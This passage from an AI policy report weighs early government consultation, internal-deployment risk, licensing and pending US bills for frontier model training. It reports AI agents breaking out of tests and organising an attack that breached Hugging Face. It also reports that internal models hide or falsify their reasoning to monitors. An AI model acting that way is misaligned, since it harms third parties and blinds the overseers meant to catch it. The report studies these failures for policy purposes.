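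After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. A developer can therefore change course late in training, though OpenAI reports that doing so brought significant costs and delays to its research.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Developers normally use a new model internally before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for about six months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks only every three months by default, so a model could go from first use to launch between two summaries.

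Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. A model used internally may have access to the code and computers that the developer uses to build its successors, and staff may work with versions that have no safeguards. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could corrupt the training of later models or copy the weights out of the company. CFG similarly argues that not releasing a dangerous model offers no protection if someone steals it.

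Outsiders also have little chance to notice problems in a model used only inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix faults in released products, but that internal use attracts none.

The gap between internal and public models may now be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the two companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had found hard to control in tests. Some people in and around the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If that happened, a government that saw models only at release would never see the most capable ones.

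An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The companies set these rules themselves and can change them.

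### Does most of the controllable risk lie in deployment?

The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, that regulators should concentrate on how developers and users deploy a model. If nobody can reliably predict a model's skills from its training plan, early reviewers would have little basis for judging the model. CFG's argument that dangerous abilities may appear only after release also weakens the case for early review, because a reviewer could not see those abilities in the training plan.

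The July incident provides the best support for this view. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test that gives a model the same kind of hacking task and measures how often it tries to break into the systems around it. Adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

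These measures are cheaper than retraining a model, and a developer can add them late. But OpenAI tested them on behaviour it already knew about, and they may work less well on new behaviour. The monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A factor of 100 may also be too little if a company runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, and one success is enough to cause harm.

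A company that runs its model as a service still has the most options at deployment. It can limit who uses the model, which tools they can connect, and how many agents run at once. This applies to internal use too, so "deployment" has to start when the company first uses the model, including in tests.

The argument is much weaker for models with downloadable weights, because the developer controls none of these things once people have copies. The choice of what to leave out of the pretraining data then matters more, since users can remove safeguards more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

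## What would early consultation on a frontier model have to look like?

Developers of reactors, aircraft and medical devices seek early advice mainly because they will later need a licence. The NRC refused Oklo a reactor licence after a review of almost two years because the company had not supplied basic safety information. Advice that prevents such a refusal is worth paying for. Most developers of frontier models face no licensing decision, so if an official warns one that its training plan looks dangerous, it is still free to start training immediately.

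Early opinions also matter more when a company will later need a licence. When ONR puts a preliminary reactor design on the lowest of its three levels, the company learns that the design would probably fail a later assessment. Without a licensing requirement, an AI developer could ignore the same rating for a training plan without consequence. Government testers can still offer developers classified knowledge of weapons, for example, which helps explain why companies let them test finished models. That knowledge is a weaker reason to show officials a training plan, which reveals valuable trade secrets before there is any model to test.

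### What could replace the licence?

Liability would make developers pay for harm their models cause. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, proposed in March 2026, combines new liability standards with mandatory outside audits, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Developers would have a reason to seek early advice if courts treated following that advice as evidence of reasonable care. But liability is less of a deterrent against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion risks causing $500 billion of damage, it stands to lose only a fifth of what the public would.

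**Procurement** relies on the government's power as a customer. The Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports an advocacy group's proposal to screen advanced models before release and deny contracts to developers whose models fail. This would influence companies that want government business, but a developer that sells mainly to consumers could do without the contracts.

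Market access is a stronger incentive because it affects all of a developer's customers in a territory. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a risky model, wherever its developer is based. That gives developers a reason to ask early what the Commission will expect, but the AI Act has no procedure for answering them before training.

A **power to block release** comes closest to a licence. But a licence requires the developer to wait for approval, while a power to block lets it go ahead unless the government objects in time, so the developer benefits from delay and missing evidence. Developers will also have little reason to consult if they expect the government to use the power rarely or unpredictably. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were unpredictable.

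### From licences to testing without a veto

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposes requirements at three points: when a company assembles the computing hardware, when it trains the model, and when it deploys it. For example, Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith's main reason for starting early is that a rival state could steal a model from a poorly protected data centre during training, and a deployment licence would come too late to prevent this.

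Smith also suggests a simpler version, in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy a model but must show that it followed certain rules during training. This version might encourage early consultation the most, because a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training would want to know what it would later have to prove. The company would still need to protect the model during training, and the licence requirement would not cover a model it used only internally.

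Under FDA-style approval, the developer would run required trials and the regulator would decide based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools. Approval would be easier for a particular system with a stated use than for a general-purpose model.

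A developer could also begin its safety case before training by writing down why it expects the finished model to be safe enough, which assumptions this depends on, and what tests would prove them wrong. Suppose it argues that the model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen because it removed the relevant biology from the training data. Reviewers could ask what happens when the model has a search engine, a weakness the filtering experiments revealed. Similar questions might have shown that Boeing's unstated assumption about the 787 battery was wrong. But a safety case written before training can only address dangers somebody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, did not expect its agents to organise an attack together.

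Mandatory testing without a veto is less demanding for both sides. The developer must hand over the model, but officials do not have to certify that it is safe, which current tests could hardly establish. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that voluntary sharing "lacks real teeth" and that developers must share dangerous models with the government before release. Compulsory access would stop companies from withholding models from testers they dislike, but it would not make them fix what the testers find. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the serious findings it counted.

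### The American bills

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of these ideas.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Could the government stop a release? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | Yes, but the company could go to court | Stalled in late September 2026 |
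| Senator Cantwell's framework | Meet federal standards and undergo continuous testing and audits | Undecided | Principles published 7 October 2026, without a bill |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA full access before release | Review required, no veto reported | Introduced 18 September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit the largest models to the Energy Department for testing | Testing must come before release | Sponsors seeking a vote in September 2026 |
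| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors | No veto reported | Draft published June 2026 |

The proposal under discussion in the Senate would go furthest. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a planned duty of care and a power to block certain models that the government judges unsafe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. If so, developers would have good reason to ask beforehand what counts as proof. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

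The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her plan would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards and would apply stricter oversight to models that show dangerous capabilities. Government and outside testers would check models continuously, and developers would have to report serious incidents. Her staff have left enforcement, which could include civil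 or criminal penalties, for later discussions. Without knowing the penalty, it is hard to say how strongly the plan would encourage early consultation.

Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with the New York Republican Mike Lawler. Under the bill, the NSA would test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill is broader than the June 2026 executive order, which is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities.

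Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Risk Evaluation Act after earlier proposing full licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the testing as a condition of reaching the market. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote.

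On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another House plan. Five days later, Gottheimer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the RSI Safety Act, which covers AI systems that improve themselves, according to Targeted News Service.

Support for binding rules extends beyond Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for enforceable government standards (ARI, 2026). They argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and they want models independently examined before internal use as well as before public release. OpenAI is also lobbying for mandatory national requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms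 and beyond*. The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, partly because it is concerned that American companies might fall behind.

Most of these proposals concentrate on the period just before release. A law can bring officials in earlier only if it applies to something a developer knows before training. The Risk Evaluation Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which a developer can estimate from its plan. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and training token. With 20 tokens per parameter, the calculation is:

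6 × N × 20N = 10²⁶, so N ≈ 913 billion parameters

The developer would cross the threshold by training a model of about 913 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and would know this months in advance. The June order instead depends on a model's cyber capability, which nobody can measure until the model exists. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a better training method can make a smaller model more capable, but it is known in time for early consultation.

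### A consultation calendar for one training run

Suppose a developer plans to pretrain a model from 1 March to 31 May, then spend June and July on reinforcement learning. It hopes to release the model on 1 October. The three levels of British reactor review might apply to this run as follows.

| Level | When | What reviewers ask | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and workshops | January and February | What will the training data leave out? What abilities does the developer expect? What result would make it stop? | Data, model size, security and the training plan |
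| Preliminary review | May to July | Does a saved copy match the forecast? Are agents cheating on tasks or evading controls? Who can use the model internally? | Reinforcement learning, internal access and monitoring |
| Full assessment | August and September | Does the evidence support the safety case for the final model, with its tools and safeguards? | Safeguards, tools, release date, or whether to release at all |

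At the first level, a reactor company gets a written record. A model developer would need more than that, because its choice of training data is hard to reverse. The reviewers could give a quick written view on the data and security plans, using the three-level scale from the British preliminary review. Like ONR's inspectors, they should comment on the developer's proposals without designing the training themselves.

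The developer should also commit to how it will respond to test results before it knows them. For example, it might predict that the finished model will complete 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and agree that if any copy completes 50%, it will cut the model off from the internet, restrict staff access and tell the reviewers within a day. If the copy saved at the end of pretraining completes 35%, and by mid-July, after weeks of reinforcement learning, the model completes 55%, the developer would have to take those steps.

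An early agreement can still work if the developer's forecast of a model's capabilities turns out to be wrong. This partly answers the objection that nobody can review those capabilities before training, since reviewers need to know only what the developer will do if the forecast fails. The method depends on testing often enough to notice when capabilities depart from the forecast, and it covers only the abilities someone has chosen to measure.

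The British timetable for a preliminary review would just fit. If the developer's submission is due on 1 June, the two sides meet on 4 May to discuss what it should contain. The reviewers send comments by 29 June, the developer answers by 13 July, and a workshop on 27 July covers any unresolved issues. But four weeks between submission and comments is too long to wait for advice about agents that have started breaking out of their test environment. The reviewers would need a separate channel for urgent problems, and both sides would need authority to pause the run.

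The full assessment gets two months, far less time than a reactor design needs. The reviewers could finish in that time only by relying on what they had learned since January and concentrating on changes. They would need the final weights, a version without safeguards, and the tools and agent software that the developer planned to release. A signed list of changes since the preliminary review would guard against relying on an outdated description, as one part of the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

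### How fast would the reviews have to be?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the number of doublings during a review would be its length in months divided by 3.6.

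| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government preview under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| FDA answer to a Pre-Submission | 70 days | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| British preliminary design review, one topic | 12 weeks | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| Typical ONR observation on the Rolls-Royce SMR | 14 months | 3.9 | 15 times |
| Full GDA of the Rolls-Royce SMR, as planned | 57 months | 15.8 | 58,000 times |

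The bottom row is not a forecast, since few people would trust the trend that far. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, and 58,000 times that is almost 800 years of full-time work. But the row does show that a developer could not wait for a review as long as a GDA, because its model would be obsolete long before the review finished.

The comparison describes the best models in general, not the model under review. A model with frozen weights does not improve on its own while inspectors study it, though people may find better ways to use it. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A developer might still accept a 12-week review that ran alongside training, since it would not delay the release.

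Regulators could do the slower parts of their review on methods that several models share. As reactor companies do with the NRC's topical reports, a developer could seek approval for the way it filters data or monitors its agents, and then show that the method still works for each new model. The approval would need to expire quickly, because at the rate METR reports, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and monitoring that worked on last year's agents might not work on the next ones.

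### Objections to early consultation

Officials do not yet have suitable standards for judging a training plan. Smith acknowledged in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and developers still disagree with officials about which weaknesses matter. However, the FAA also started without suitable standards for the 787's batteries and Joby's air taxi. AI reviewers could start with questions and required evidence, then turn what they learned into standards. Until then, they could not honestly promise much. A formal approval like the British Design Acceptance Confirmation would imply more confidence in a model than anyone could justify.

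Compulsory consultation could also entrench the largest companies. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $100 million run. OpenAI may sincerely support mandatory rules, but it could also afford them more easily than a smaller rival. Size thresholds would exempt most small developers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would also exempt a new company that had raised billions from investors but earned little, so a threshold based on computing power would be better. Publishing the general questions and standards would also help newcomers, as the FAA's published conditions do.

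Confidentiality is a harder problem before training than after release. A leaked training plan would help competitors, and an office that held plans from several companies would attract spies. Reviewers could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Companies already share unfinished plans with the FDA in confidence, but an AI regulator should at least publish a basic record of its contacts with developers to guard against capture.

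The government may not have enough people who can judge a training run. Smith points out that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities, and suggests that the Energy Department's national laboratories could help. An aide working on Cantwell's plan proposed that government specialists test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers examine whether agents deceive their operators. Developers could pay for this work, as reactor companies do, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to choose the tests and challenge the results. A programme limited to a few of the largest training runs would be a more realistic start than one covering every advanced model.

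Early consultation matters most for open-weight models, where the gap is also larger. Cantwell's standards would cover these models, and an American developer could consult before release like any other. However, a foreign developer that publishes weights online may never seek permission to sell anything in the United States. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese open-weight models on government systems, but private users could still download them.

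Some officials may conclude that domestic developers should not have to slow down while foreign ones carry on. That is a stronger argument against long delays than against a review that runs during training. Whatever other countries do, domestic oversight could help prevent accidents inside American companies, such as OpenAI's in July. To reduce the risk from foreign open-weight models, the United States would need agreements with the countries where developers train them, or better defences against their misuse.
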